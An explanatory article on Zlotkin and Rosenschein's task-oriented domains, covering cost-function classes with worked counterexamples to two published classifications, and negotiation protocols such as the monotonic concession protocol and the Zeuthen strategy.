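# Task-oriented domains and lying about tasks in negotiation between agents

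## Agents that can trade jobs, and why one might lie

A task-oriented domain is a mathematical model of bargaining over work. Several agents each have a list of jobs. Each could finish its own list alone, but they may all save effort by trading jobs before they start. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed the model from the late 1980s for computer programs that negotiate on behalf of different owners. Much of their work on it is about dishonesty. An agent can sometimes get a better deal by misstating its list, and they wanted bargaining rules that would prevent such gains.

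Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe two neighbours in much the same position. One parent has three children at three different schools, and the other has four children to drive. Each can manage alone, and if they never agree on a carpool, neither is worse off than if the other lived elsewhere. But if one child from each house goes to the same school, one car can take both and save a trip. The parents could alternate days, toss a coin each morning, or agree that one of them always takes those two children while the other drives the rest. Who gains most depends on the arrangement, so a parent might hide a school run or invent one to get a better deal.

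### The postmen

The theory began with an example in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989). Two agents start at a post office, each with a bag of letters. Each must deliver its letters to the right mailboxes and return, walking as few metres as possible. An agent can carry any number of letters, and a mailbox never fills up. Before they set out, the agents can swap letters, which adds nothing to the distance they walk. If both have letters for the same street, it makes sense for only one of them to go there.

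The general definition consists of a set of all possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function c. For any finite set of tasks X, c(X) is the cost for one agent to do everything in X. Doing nothing must cost nothing, so c(∅) = 0. The function must also be monotone, which means that adding tasks never lowers the cost, so c(X) ≤ c(Y) whenever X is contained in Y. For the postmen, c(X) is the length of the shortest round trip from the post office through every address in X. Cost functions fall into classes, including subadditive, concave and modular, according to how the costs of two lists combine. The class strongly affects whether agents have reason to be honest.

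The cost of a list depends only on what is in it, not on which agent does the work or what anyone else is doing at the time. The agents are therefore equally able. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein's companion article on a wider family of problems, describes the independence from other agents' actions as an absence of side effects. One postman cannot block another's route or deliver another's letter by accident. To get help with a letter, an agent has to declare it and hand it over.

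An encounter is one meeting of agents, described by each agent's list of tasks: T₁ for agent 1, T₂ for agent 2, and so on. Agent 1's stand-alone cost, c(T₁), is the cost of doing its own list with no deal. In the 1989 paper a task was a single letter, and no letter was in both agents' bags. By 1996 a task was an address, and an agent "has task y" if it holds at least one letter for y. Two agents can then have the same task, in which case the second visit to that address is wasted.

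### A map with three houses

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use star-shaped maps, in which each road runs from the post office to a single house, for some of their examples because the costs are easy to calculate. An agent has to return to the post office between any two houses, so the cost of a list of deliveries is the sum of its round trips. Suppose houses x, y and w have round trips of 10, 4 and 2. Agent 1 has letters for all three, so its stand-alone cost is 10 + 4 + 2 = 16. Agent 2 has letters for y and w, so its stand-alone cost is 4 + 2 = 6. If each delivers its own letters, they walk 22 units in total, but one agent could make all the deliveries by walking 16. The two agents can bargain only over the difference of 6, which is the distance saved by not visiting y and w a second time.

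A deal is a pair of lists (D₁, D₂) that between them cover everything in T₁ and T₂. Agent 1 commits itself to doing D₁ and agent 2 to doing D₂. An agent's utility from a deal is its stand-alone cost minus its cost under the deal:

Utility₁ = c(T₁) − c(D₁), and likewise for agent 2.

If a deal includes a lottery over who does what, the expected cost replaces c(D₁). If the talks fail, each agent does its own tasks. This fallback, called the conflict deal (T₁, T₂), gives both agents a utility of 0. Either agent can get 0 by walking away, so neither will accept a deal that gives it less.

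Here is the conflict deal on the star map, followed by five ways of dividing the houses.

| Agent 1 visits | Agent 2 visits | Costs (1, 2) | Utilities (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, w | y, w (conflict deal) | 16, 6 | 0, 0 |
| x, y, w | nothing | 16, 0 | 0, 6 |
| x, y | w | 14, 2 | 2, 4 |
| x, w | y | 12, 4 | 4, 2 |
| x | y, w | 10, 6 | 6, 0 |
| y, w | x | 6, 10 | 10, −4 |

Agent 2 will refuse the last of these divisions, and any other that sends it to x, because that trip alone costs more than its whole original round. The agents save a total of 6 in each of the four divisions above that one, and moving from one of the four to another always makes one agent better off and the other worse off. So the agents have good reason to make a deal but no shared reason to prefer a particular one.

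Bargaining rules have to settle that, and they use the agents' utilities. Utilities are calculated from stand-alone costs, which depend on the letters each agent has, and only agent 1 knows which letters agent 1 has. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that the map is common knowledge but the contents of the bags are not. In their remedy, both agents announce their letters simultaneously before the talks, then bargain as though both announcements were true. An agent can exploit this by leaving a letter off its list or announcing one that does not exist. Either lie changes what the agent appears to have at stake, and so which division looks like a reasonable compromise. But the other agent won't deliver a letter it hasn't heard of, so an agent that hides a letter must deliver it itself. Hiding it helps only if the better terms on everything else outweigh any extra travel.

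### Why nobody can simply require honesty

If one engineer built both postmen, the problem would disappear, because the engineer could program them to tell the truth. Zlotkin and Rosenschein are concerned with agents built by different companies, such as AT&T's and MCI's computers, which might shift message traffic between the two telephone networks while each serves its own company's interests. No one can set the preferences of both machines or compel a company to build its agent in a certain way, and the two researchers doubt that such an order would work.

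The companies can meet beforehand and agree on a protocol, meaning the rules of the negotiation. These rules set which deals the agents may propose and in what order they make and answer offers. The protocol leaves open each agent's strategy, which is how the agent negotiates within the rules. A strategy can only be recommended to the companies, but a company would adopt it out of self-interest if it came with a proof that no other strategy would serve its agent better.

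Mechanism design, the branch of game theory that deals with this sort of problem, looks for rules under which self-interested players will bring about a desired result. Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate it with pollution. Everyone wants cleaner air but wants others to pay for it, so a government might tax polluting factories and give a tax credit to people who buy electric cars, which would give even self-interested people a reason to pollute less. They use "mechanism" to mean a protocol together with a strategy for it.

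A mechanism is incentive-compatible if an agent does best by declaring its true tasks when the others do the same. In game theory's terms, telling the truth is an equilibrium. A general result called the revelation principle gives some support for asking agents for their task lists directly. Whatever a designer can achieve through indirect rules, they can also achieve by asking each player for its private information, under rules that make the true answer the best one. Those rules may be complicated, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein wanted theirs to be simple as well.

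The definition is weaker than it may sound, because it does not cover what an agent should do when the other one is lying, and it does not rule out other equilibria. The two researchers are content if one good equilibrium exists, because the companies can agree at their meeting to play that one. The 1989 test is strict in another respect, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein ask whether an agent could gain by lying even if it knew exactly which letters the other agent had. A proof that lying never helps therefore holds however much the liar knows, but an example in which lying does help may depend on knowledge that a real agent would rarely have.

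### What makes a mechanism good

Honesty matters here as a means to other goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein name five qualities that the companies might look for. The first is efficiency, which they take mainly as Pareto optimality, meaning that no other deal would make one agent better off without making another worse off. The largest total saving is a secondary aim, since no self-interested agent would accept less for the sake of the total. The 1996 article on task-oriented domains mistakenly treats the two standards as independent, but the companion article gets this right. A deal with the largest possible total must be Pareto optimal, because any deal that helped one agent and hurt nobody would have a larger total.

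Stability means that no company gains by building its agent differently from the way the meeting recommended. It matters most in open systems, where new agents with unfamiliar strategies keep arriving. Efficiency also depends on stability, because agents with a motive to lie will spend effort finding out each other's true lists, and two agents trying to outguess each other can end up with a deal that suits neither.

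The other three are more practical. A simple mechanism needs little computation and communication, and stability helps with this too, since an agent that can't gain by outwitting its opponent need not try. A distributed mechanism has no central decision-maker, which could become a bottleneck or bring down the whole system by failing. A symmetric mechanism doesn't treat agents differently for irrelevant reasons, such as who manufactured them, though an agent with a longer list of tasks may well get a different deal. These qualities can conflict, especially efficiency and stability, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave it to the designers to decide which matter most.

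### The assumptions

Five assumptions carry most of the weight in what follows.

1. Each agent maximizes its expected utility. It prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50, so a coin toss over who does the work is as good to it as a sure deal with the same average cost.
2. Everyone knows the cost function. Both postmen have the same map, and only the lists of tasks are private.
3. There is no history. Each negotiation stands alone, with no reputations and no promises about next time.
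4. Deals are enforceable. If one agent undertakes to deliver another's letter, the other can check that it did.
5. Nobody discovers a lie after the talks are over. An agent that hid a letter can walk off and deliver it unobserved.

The fifth allows for a lie to be discovered during the negotiation, as when one agent asks for a letter that the other has only pretended to have. For that case, Zlotkin and Rosenschein allow an infinite penalty, so even a tiny chance of exposure deters the lie. The lies still of interest are the ones they call safe, which nobody can uncover in time. Their companion article also specifies that agents can measure their utilities in common units, have the same abilities at the same cost, and cannot pay each other money to even out a lopsided deal.

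Some of these assumptions make lying easier than usual. Neighbours who see each other every morning would soon notice an imaginary school run and remember it. A proof that honesty is in an agent's interest even without memory or later discovery is therefore stronger, but a lie that helps an agent under these assumptions may not work if the agents meet again. Other assumptions restrict lying, since an agent with a known cost function and the same abilities as the others can lie only about its list. A real delivery firm could also lie about what a trip costs, because its rival does not know its fuel bill.

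### Where the model came from

This research began at Stanford with *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985). Almost everyone then working on groups of intelligent programs assumed that the programs had compatible goals and would help one another. Rosenschein and Genesereth named this the "benevolent agent assumption" and dropped it. In their model, each agent lists the joint actions it would accept, and any action on everyone's list can become a binding deal. The agents had only one simultaneous round of offers. The 1989 postmen paper, which drew on Zlotkin's master's thesis of the year before, replaced this with a step-by-step exchange of concessions and raised the question of lying about tasks. It showed that certain lies benefited the liar in certain cases, but it did not explain which features of the postmen's situation made this possible. *A Domain Theory for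 Task Oriented Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1993) gave a general account, in which whether lying can benefit an agent depends on the cost function and on the kind of deal the agents may make. Rosenschein and Zlotkin then published a book, *Rules of Encounter* (1994), and the 1996 journal article, which has the proofs in an appendix. On a Hebrew University page about his own work, Rosenschein claims that the 1985 paper was the first in artificial intelligence to use game theory to analyse how agents interact, and that the 1989 paper brought mechanism design into the field.

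## Which cost functions the classic domains have

The general definition of a task-oriented domain does not specify how the cost of a combined task list compares with the costs of its parts. Zlotkin and Rosenschein used that comparison to define three classes of cost function, and they sorted several example domains into them. Most of their classifications are right, but a few lines of arithmetic show that two are wrong.

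### Subadditive, concave and modular

A cost function is subadditive if, for any two lists X and Y,

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y).

X ∪ Y is the combined list, with any task that appears in both lists counted once. Doing the combined list never costs more than doing the two lists separately, and may cost less.

A cost function is concave if, whenever X is part of a longer list Y, and for any further list Z,

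c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X).

Each side of the inequality is the extra cost of taking on Z. That extra cost is no greater for an agent with the longer list than it would be with the shorter one.

A cost function is modular if

c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y),

where X ∩ Y contains the tasks that the two lists share. On the star map with houses x, y and w, visiting x and y costs 14 and visiting y and w costs 6. Subtracting 4 for y, which is on both lists, gives 16, and that is the cost of visiting all three. Since c(∅) = 0, the costs of two lists with nothing in common simply add up. Every task in a modular domain therefore has a fixed price, and a list costs the sum of its prices.

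"Concave" is a game theorist's word. In optimization theory the usual word is "submodular", and the usual definition is the modular equation with an inequality in it:

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y).

The two definitions agree for any function that never falls as tasks are added, which includes every cost function in a task-oriented domain. To test a particular domain, it is enough to check, for each list S and each pair of tasks i and j outside it, that the cost of S with i plus the cost of S with j is at least the cost of S with both plus the cost of S alone. This avoids trying every X, Y and Z, and takes 672 comparisons when there are seven possible tasks.

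Every modular cost function is concave. Suppose X is a subset of Y. By the modular equation, adding Z to X costs c(Z) − c(X ∩ Z) extra, and adding Z to Y costs c(Z) − c(Y ∩ Z) extra. Y contains every task that X shares with Z, and adding tasks never lowers the cost, so c(Y ∩ Z) is at least c(X ∩ Z). Adding Z therefore raises the cost of Y by no more than it raises the cost of X.

Every concave cost function is subadditive. If X is the empty list, the concave inequality becomes c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(Z), and adding c(Y) to both sides gives the subadditive inequality, c(Y ∪ Z) ≤ c(Y) + c(Z).

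Neither implication works in reverse. Suppose a road runs 5 units from the post office to a junction, and two houses stand 1 unit beyond the junction on separate lanes. Visiting either house costs 12, but visiting both costs 14, because the agent walks the shared road only once each way. A modular function would give 24. The function is still concave, because adding the second house costs 2 rather than the 12 it would cost alone. The postmen also provide an example that is subadditive but not concave, though it is a little more complicated.

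### The classic domains

The table lists the narrowest class for each domain, since a modular domain also belongs to the two wider classes. The third column shows the class Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave in 1996, and the last shows the class the arithmetic below supports.

| Domain | Cost of a list | Class in 1996 | Class on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery without return | shortest path through the addresses | none of the three | none of the three |
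| Postmen, any map | shortest round trip | subadditive | subadditive |
| Postmen, map without loops | shortest round trip | concave | concave |
| Postmen, star with the office at its centre | sum of separate round trips | modular | modular |
| Postmen, all places joined by equal roads | shortest round trip | modular | concave |
| Faxes | sum of connection charges | modular | modular |
| Database queries | fewest database operations | concave | subadditive |
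| Black and white holes | fewest peg movements | subadditive | subadditive |

The delivery domain is like the postmen domain, except that its drivers, who take containers from a distribution point to warehouses, don't have to come back. Suppose warehouse a is 1 unit to the left of the distribution point and warehouse b is 1 unit to the right. Reaching either one costs 1, but visiting both costs 3, because the driver must go to one and then travel 2 units to the other. That is more than 1 + 1, so the cost function isn't subadditive.

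If the drivers had to return, the costs would be 2, 2 and 4, so the combined list would cost no more than the two separate lists. This holds on any map, because a round trip for X ends where a round trip for Y begins. An agent with both lists can always make one trip and then the other, so its cost is never more than c(X) + c(Y). Without the return trip, finishing the first list may leave the driver in a bad place to start the second. Giving all the work to one agent can then be wasteful, since two drivers could reach the two warehouses for a total of 2. Most of the 1996 analysis considers only pairs of agents with subadditive costs, which excludes such domains.

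### Tasks with fixed parts

The fax domain is the simplest case. An agent pays to connect to each destination and can then send any number of faxes there at no extra cost. If two agents each have faxes for Paris and London, each would pay for two connections alone, but they can agree that one will send all the Paris faxes and the other all the London faxes. A connection to Paris costs the same whether or not the agent also connects to London, so the cost function is modular.

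The star map works the same way as long as the post office is at the centre, because no two houses share any road. If the post office stood at the end of one arm, every trip would begin and end on that arm. The agent would travel out and back along it once however many houses it visited, so the costs would be concave but not modular.

The same reasoning covers any tree, meaning a map without loops. Only one route leads from the post office to each house without doubling back, so the shortest round trip uses exactly the roads on those routes, each of them twice, once in each direction. Adding a house z lengthens the trip by twice the distance from z to the nearest point already on the round. Adding houses to the list never removes roads from the round, so z can't be further from the longer round than from the shorter one. This is the main step in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's proof that the postmen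 domain is concave on trees. They then extend it from one extra house to any number by adding the houses one at a time.

When the roads form a tree, each house requires a fixed set of roads, and each road in the combined set counts once toward the agent's cost. Any domain with that structure is concave, whether the shared parts are roads, phone connections or pieces of a computation, because the more parts an agent's tasks already require, the fewer new ones another task can add. If no two tasks have a part in common, the domain is modular. Concavity can fail when there is more than one way to do a task and the best way depends on the agent's other tasks.

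### Tasks with alternative routes

That happens to the postmen on a map with loops. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example has eight places, and its costs fit a map with three separate routes from the post office at a to a house at d. One route passes through h, another through b and c, and the third through g, f and e. Every road has length 1, so the routes have lengths 2, 3 and 4.

Suppose an agent has letters for d, e, f and g. Its shortest trip goes out along the long route and back along the short one, for a total distance of 4 + 2 = 6. The short route passes h, so a letter for h would not lengthen the trip.

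If the agent also has letters for b and c, it walks out along the long route and comes back through c and b, which takes 4 + 3 = 7 steps. The house at h is no longer on its way, so a separate trip there and back brings the total to 9. No shorter tour exists. Visiting all eight places in 8 steps would require a loop that passes through each place exactly once, which is impossible here because three routes connect the same two places.

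| The agent's list | Cost without h | Cost with h | Extra cost of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| d, e, f, g | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| b, c, d, e, f, g | 7 | 9 | 2 |

The same letter adds more to the cost when the agent has more to do, so the domain is not concave. It is still subadditive, because the agent returns home at the end.

The black and white hole domain has identical pegs, a basket to keep them in, and holes that each hold at most one peg. One agent cares only about the black holes and the other only about the white ones, and each has a list of holes to fill or empty. An agent can hold one peg at a time. Picking up a peg and putting one down each cost 1.

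One move can take a peg out of a hole that has to be empty and put it into a hole that has to be full. An agent with F holes to fill and E holes to empty therefore needs as many moves as the larger of the two numbers, and each move costs 2. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, hole 1 is empty and holes 2 and 3 are full. Filling hole 1 costs 2. If the agent also has to empty hole 3, the cost is still 2, because the peg from hole 3 can go into hole 1. Filling hole 1 and emptying hole 2 also costs 2, but the peg from hole 2 then fills hole 1, so emptying hole 3 as well takes a second move and raises the cost to 4. Emptying hole 3 therefore adds 2 to the cost of the longer list of jobs and nothing to the cost of the shorter one.

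These figures assume that the agent puts down the last peg, which the published definition of the domain doesn't state. If an agent could finish with a peg in its hand, emptying hole 2 or hole 3 alone would cost 1, but emptying both would cost 3. The domain would then not be subadditive, for the same reason that delivery without return is not.

### Two classifications that fail

Zlotkin and Rosenschein class the postmen domain as modular on maps where a road of the same length joins every pair of places. If each road has length 1, an agent with letters for |X| different houses walks from the office to the first house, then straight from house to house, and then home. The cost is c(X) = |X| + 1. They put this formula into the modular equation:

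|X ∪ Y| + 1 = (|X| + 1) + (|Y| + 1) − (|X ∩ Y| + 1).

The equation holds only when X and Y have at least one house in common. If they have none, the last bracket should be c(∅) = 0, but the formula makes it 1. For example, two houses that each cost 2 alone cost 3 together, whereas a modular function would give 4.

These maps are concave. The first house on a list adds 2 to the cost and every later house adds 1, so the cost of an extra house never goes up as the list grows. Each house accounts for 1, and the remaining 1 is the cost of going out at all, which all the tasks share. Treating these maps as modular is a small error, but a guarantee of honesty that depends on modularity doesn't automatically apply to them.

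In the database domain, several agents query the same database, and each query asks for a set of records. The cost of a list of queries is the smallest number of database operations that produces all the answers, and an agent can use one result as an input to other queries. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, one agent wants the women in a company who earn over $50,000 and another wants the women with more than ten years' seniority. Both need the list of women, so one agent can extract it for both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein class the domain as concave but offer no proof.

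Here is a test that a reader can repeat. Suppose the database holds five lists of employees: A contains the women, B the people who earn over $50,000, C those with more than ten years' seniority, D the managers and E the staff in one branch office. Each operation combines two lists, either by taking the people who are on both (∩) or by taking everyone on either (∪). There are three queries:

- x = A ∩ B ∩ C, the well-paid women with long service
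- y = (B ∩ C) ∪ D, the well-paid people with long service, plus all the managers
- z = (A ∩ B) ∪ E, the well-paid women, plus everyone in the branch office

| Queries | A cheapest plan | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| x | find A ∩ B, then combine it with C | 2 |
| x, z | find A ∩ B, then use it for both x and z | 3 |
| x, y | find B ∩ C, then use it for both x and y | 3 |
| x, y, z | find A ∩ B and B ∩ C, then x, y and z | 5 |

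Query z adds 1 to the cost of x alone but 2 to the cost of x and y together, which violates the concavity inequality.

No plan can answer all three queries in four operations. Each answer depends on three of the stored lists, so the first operation cannot produce any of them. A four-operation plan could therefore compute only one intermediate result. That result would have to be B ∩ C for query y and A ∩ B for query z, and neither y nor z can be computed in fewer operations from one of the other answers.

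The cause is the same as for the postmen. There are two good ways to compute x, one of which helps with z and the other with y. An agent with x and z can choose the one that helps with z, but if it also has y, it can't get both savings from the same step.

The example depends on how one counts operations. If a single operation could intersect any number of lists, x would cost 1, z would add 2 in both cases, and this violation would disappear. If extracting each of the five lists also cost one operation, z would add 2 after x and 3 after x and y, so the violation would remain. The domain would be concave if the software always broke a given query into the same pieces. But the published definition uses the smallest number of operations, so shared subqueries can break concavity. The domain is still subadditive, because an agent can always answer one set of queries and then the other. There seems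 to be no published correction of either classification.

### Which maps make the postmen concave

The cost function is concave on trees but not on the eight-place map, which leaves open which other maps make it concave. Other researchers, working on delivery costs and how to share them, settled the question around the time the 1996 article appeared. Herer and Penn (1995), in *Characterizations of naturally submodular graphs*, studied maps on which the length of the shortest tour is submodular.

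Platz (2019), in *On the Submodularity of Multi-depot Traveling Salesman Games*, states that the tour cost is concave for every choice of road lengths exactly when no pair of places has a minimal separating set of more than two places. A set of other places separates a pair if, ignoring any direct road between the two, closing every place in the set would leave no route from one to the other. The set is minimal if no smaller set inside it also separates the pair.

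On the eight-place map, cutting a off from d requires closing one place on each of three routes, such as b, h and g, so the map fails. A map passes if no two places are joined by three separate routes that each have a place of their own along the way. A tree has one route between any two places and a single ring road has two, so both pass, although the best way round the ring depends on the list. Two rings that share a direct road also pass, because the shared road has no place on it to close.

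The condition also leads to a smaller counterexample than the published one. Put houses p, q and r each 1 unit from the post office, and house d on the far side, 1 unit from each of the three. An agent with letters for d and p can walk out through p and home through r, a distance of 4 units, so a letter for r adds nothing to the cost. An agent with letters for d, p and q can walk out through p and home through q, also 4 units, but a letter for r then adds 2.

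No map with fewer than five places can do this. *On games arising from multi-depot Chinese postman problems* (Platz and Hamers, 2012) describes how Herer and Penn's maps can be built from pieces that join only at single places. Each piece is either a set of four places with a road between every pair, or a map that can be drawn with no roads crossing and every place on the outside edge. Every four-place map is one of Herer and Penn's, because it is either the complete four-place piece or that piece with some roads missing.

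A complete map of five places isn't on the list, even though complete maps with equal roads are concave, as found earlier, because the test requires a map to be concave for every possible choice of road lengths. A map that fails is not concave for some lengths, but may be concave for the ones it actually has. Platz cites a proof that the location of a single depot doesn't affect whether a map passes, so moving the post office doesn't make a failing map pass.

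These maps are also easy to compute with, which is useful to companies that want a concave domain. Herer and Penn give procedures that recognize such maps and find the shortest tours on them in a number of steps proportional to the number of places, whereas the shortest tour on an arbitrary map can be very hard to compute.

Small changes to the delivery problem, such as making streets one-way, can change which maps are safe. Suppose one-way streets of length 1 lead from the post office to p and to q, from each of these to d, and from d back to the office. Visiting d costs 3, and adding a letter for q costs nothing more. Visiting d and p also costs 3, but adding a letter for q then costs another 3, because the agent has to go round again. This four-place map would be safe if the streets ran both ways. *Naturally submodular digraphs and forbidden digraph configurations* (2000) characterizes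 the safe one-way maps by the patterns of streets they must not contain.

On a tree, the delivery cost is concave with one depot but may not be with two. Platz considers a sender with a vehicle at each depot and asks when the combined cost is concave (submodular). Put five places in a row, 1 unit apart, with depots at the two ends and houses 1, 2 and 3 between them. A round trip to house 2 costs 4 from either end. A vehicle coming from the left passes house 1 on the way, so a letter for house 1 adds nothing. If there is also a letter for house 3, it is cheapest to serve houses 2 and 3 together from the right, for 4. A letter for house 1 then adds 2, so the cost is not concave. Platz proves that with two or more depots, and at least three places without one, the cost is concave for every placement of the depots and every choice of road lengths only if the map contains no path of four roads.

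The answer also changes if the task is to walk a whole street, as a postman does when every house on it has mail. Granot, Hamers and Tijs (1999), in *On some balanced, totally balanced and submodular delivery games*, proved that the cost is then submodular for all street lengths if and only if the map is weakly cyclic, meaning that no street belongs to more than one loop. Suppose three parallel streets of length 1 connect the post office to a square. Walking any one of them and returning costs 2, and so does walking any two, since the postman can go out along one and back along the other. Walking all three costs 4. The third street adds nothing to a list with one street but adds 2 to a list with two. Two ring roads that share a street pass Herer and Penn's test but fail this one, so the companies have to decide whether a task is an address or a street, as well as know the map.

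## How two agents reach a deal

The cost function determines how much two agents can save, but not how they share the saving. On the star map, with round trips of 10, 4 and 2 to houses x, y and w, the agents can divide the work in four ways that each save 6 units in total but give each agent a different share. To settle on one, the agents need rules about which deals they may propose and a procedure for choosing among them.

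### Three kinds of deal

A pure deal divides all the tasks between the agents without any randomness. For example, under ({x, y}, {w}), agent 1 goes to x and y and agent 2 goes to w, which gives them utilities of 2 and 4, written (2, 4). The pure deal ({x, w}, {y}) gives (4, 2).

A mixed deal adds a lottery. The agents split the tasks into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and agree on a probability p. With probability p, agent 1 does D₁ and agent 2 does D₂. Otherwise they swap parts. Agent 1's expected cost is

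p·c(D₁) + (1 − p)·c(D₂),

and agent 2's is (1 − p)·c(D₁) + p·c(D₂). The lottery decides who takes which part, but it doesn't change the parts. A coin toss between ({x, y}, {w}) and ({x, w}, {y}) is therefore not a mixed deal in this sense, because the two divisions have different parts.

An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one part contains every task and the other is empty. On the star map, the full round costs 16. If agent 1 does it with probability 13/16, its expected cost is 13 and agent 2's is 3. Each then expects to save 3 compared with working alone.

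Some encounters offer no useful deal without a lottery. On the road that forks at a junction, visiting one of the two houses costs 12 and visiting both costs 14. If each agent has a letter for a different house, one trip instead of two would save 10 units. But whoever made that trip would walk 14 instead of 12, so neither agent would agree to make it. If they toss a fair coin to decide who goes, each has an expected cost of 7 and a utility of 5.

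### Deals that neither agent can reject or improve

A deal is individually rational if it gives each agent a utility of at least 0. The negotiation set contains the deals that are both individually rational and Pareto optimal.

On the star map, the conflict deal is individually rational but not Pareto optimal, since a deal with utilities (2, 4) is better for both agents. The division that sends agent 2 to x is Pareto optimal, since it saves the full 6 units, but it is not individually rational, since its utilities are (10, −4). The negotiation set contains four pure deals, with utilities (0, 6), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (6, 0). With mixed deals, the agents can also reach every point on the line between (0, 6) and (6, 0).

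The negotiation set always contains at least one pure deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove this by starting from the conflict deal. If it isn't Pareto optimal, some other deal is better for one agent and no worse for the other, so they move to that deal and repeat the step until no such improvement exists. A finite list of tasks can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the process must end at a Pareto-optimal deal that leaves neither agent with utility below 0.

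### Bargaining by concession

Their 1989 negotiation procedure has become a textbook example, known as the monotonic concession protocol. "Monotonic" means that an agent's demands can never rise.

1. Both agents offer a deal from the negotiation set at the same moment.
2. They have an agreement if either offer gives the other agent at least as much as that agent's own offer would. If both offers pass this test, they adopt the one with the larger product of utilities, and toss a coin if the products are equal.
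3. If there is no agreement, each agent either repeats its offer or concedes by making one that is better for the other agent.
4. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks fail and each does its own tasks.

If the number of possible deals is finite, the negotiation must end, because at least one agent has to concede in every round that leads to another, and no agent can go back on a concession. Endriss (2006) points out in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* that each agent can also check that the other has conceded, because it only has to compare the new offer with the old one by its own utility.

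The protocol doesn't specify who should concede or by how much. For that, Zlotkin and Rosenschein turned to a rule that the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had published in 1930. Suppose agent 1 has offered the deal δ₁ and agent 2 has offered δ₂. If agent 1 accepts δ₂, it gets Utility₁(δ₂) for certain. If it repeats its own offer, and agent 2 stands firm with probability q, then agent 1 gets Utility₁(δ₁) with probability 1 − q and otherwise nothing. Standing firm is worthwhile only if (1 − q)·Utility₁(δ₁) is at least Utility₁(δ₂), which means that q can be no greater than

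Risk₁ = (Utility₁(δ₁) − Utility₁(δ₂)) / Utility₁(δ₁).

The numerator is what agent 1 would lose by accepting agent 2's offer, and the denominator is what it would lose if the talks failed. Risk₁ is therefore the largest chance of failure that agent 1 should tolerate. If agent 1's own offer gives it nothing, the formula would divide by 0, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein set the risk to 1.

An agent following the Zeuthen strategy opens with the deal in the negotiation set that is best for itself. After each round, the agent with the lower risk concedes, and if the risks are equal, both concede. A conceding agent gives up just enough that the other agent must concede next.

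| Round | Agent 1's offer | Agent 2's offer | Risk₁ | Risk₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (4, 2) | agreement | agreement |

In round 3 each agent offers the other more than the other is asking for. The product of the agents' utilities is 8 for both deals, so a coin toss decides between them, and each agent has an expected utility of 3.

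The risks differ if only one agent concedes. Suppose that after round 1 agent 1 concedes by offering (4, 2) but agent 2 repeats (0, 6). Risk₁ is (4 − 0)/4 = 1, and Risk₂ is (6 − 2)/6 = 2/3. Agent 2 has the lower risk and must concede. It is demanding more, so it has more to lose if the talks fail. The economist Rasmusen uses the same intuition in a later bargaining model, where the side with the bigger share has less reason to be tough.

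An agent has to know the other agent's utilities to calculate its risk. *Negotiation among autonomous computational agents* (Lopes, Wooldridge and Novais, 2009) lists such knowledge among the assumptions that most theoretical models of negotiation make and most real settings violate. In a task-oriented domain, the agents can calculate each other's utilities from the shared cost function and the two declared task lists, but the results are only as accurate as the declarations.

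### The last step is a game of chicken

The Zeuthen strategy has a flaw, which appears between rounds 2 and 3 of the example, where it requires both agents to concede. If agent 1 knows that agent 2 will concede, it can repeat (4, 2) and get 4 for certain instead of an average of 3. Agent 2 can reason in the same way. The table shows both agents' expected utilities in each case.

| | Agent 2 concedes | Agent 2 stands firm |
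|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 concedes | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Agent 1 stands firm | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each agent does better by standing firm when the other concedes, so the Zeuthen strategy is not an equilibrium.

In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein fixed this by having the agents choose at random in the last step. If agent 2 concedes with probability r, agent 1 gets 3r + 2(1 − r) = 2 + r on average by conceding and 4r by standing firm. These are equal when r = 2/3, so if both agents concede with that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the Zeuthen strategy with this addition the extended Zeuthen strategy.

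The repair makes the strategy stable but loses some of the saving. Both agents stand firm one time in nine, in which case the talks fail, so each agent's expected utility falls from 3 to 8/3. The loss is much larger in the 1989 paper's own example of the last step, where two agents each have one letter for the same address. The negotiation set contains only the two deals in which one agent takes both letters, and that agent gains nothing. An agent that concedes while the other stands firm therefore gets 0, the same as if the talks fail. By the paper's formula, each agent should then concede with probability 0, so the talks always fail.

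The paper also wrongly describes the random choice as the game's only equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for one agent always to stand firm and the other always to concede. This wastes nothing, but the companies would have to decide in advance whose agent concedes, and the rules are supposed to be symmetric.

According to Endriss, agents negotiating over pure deals must choose between an efficient strategy that is not quite stable and a stable one that is not efficient. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's one-step protocol is simpler and avoids this choice. Each agent makes a single proposal, and the agents adopt the one with the larger product of utilities, or toss a coin if the products are equal. An agent's best strategy is to find the deals with the largest product and propose the one that gives it the most utility. On the star map, agent 1 proposes (4, 2), agent 2 proposes (2, 4), and a coin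 toss gives each an average utility of 3. If agent 1 proposed (6, 0) instead, the product would be 0 and the agents would adopt (2, 4). Endriss still finds the concession protocol worth studying because it is closer to how people bargain.

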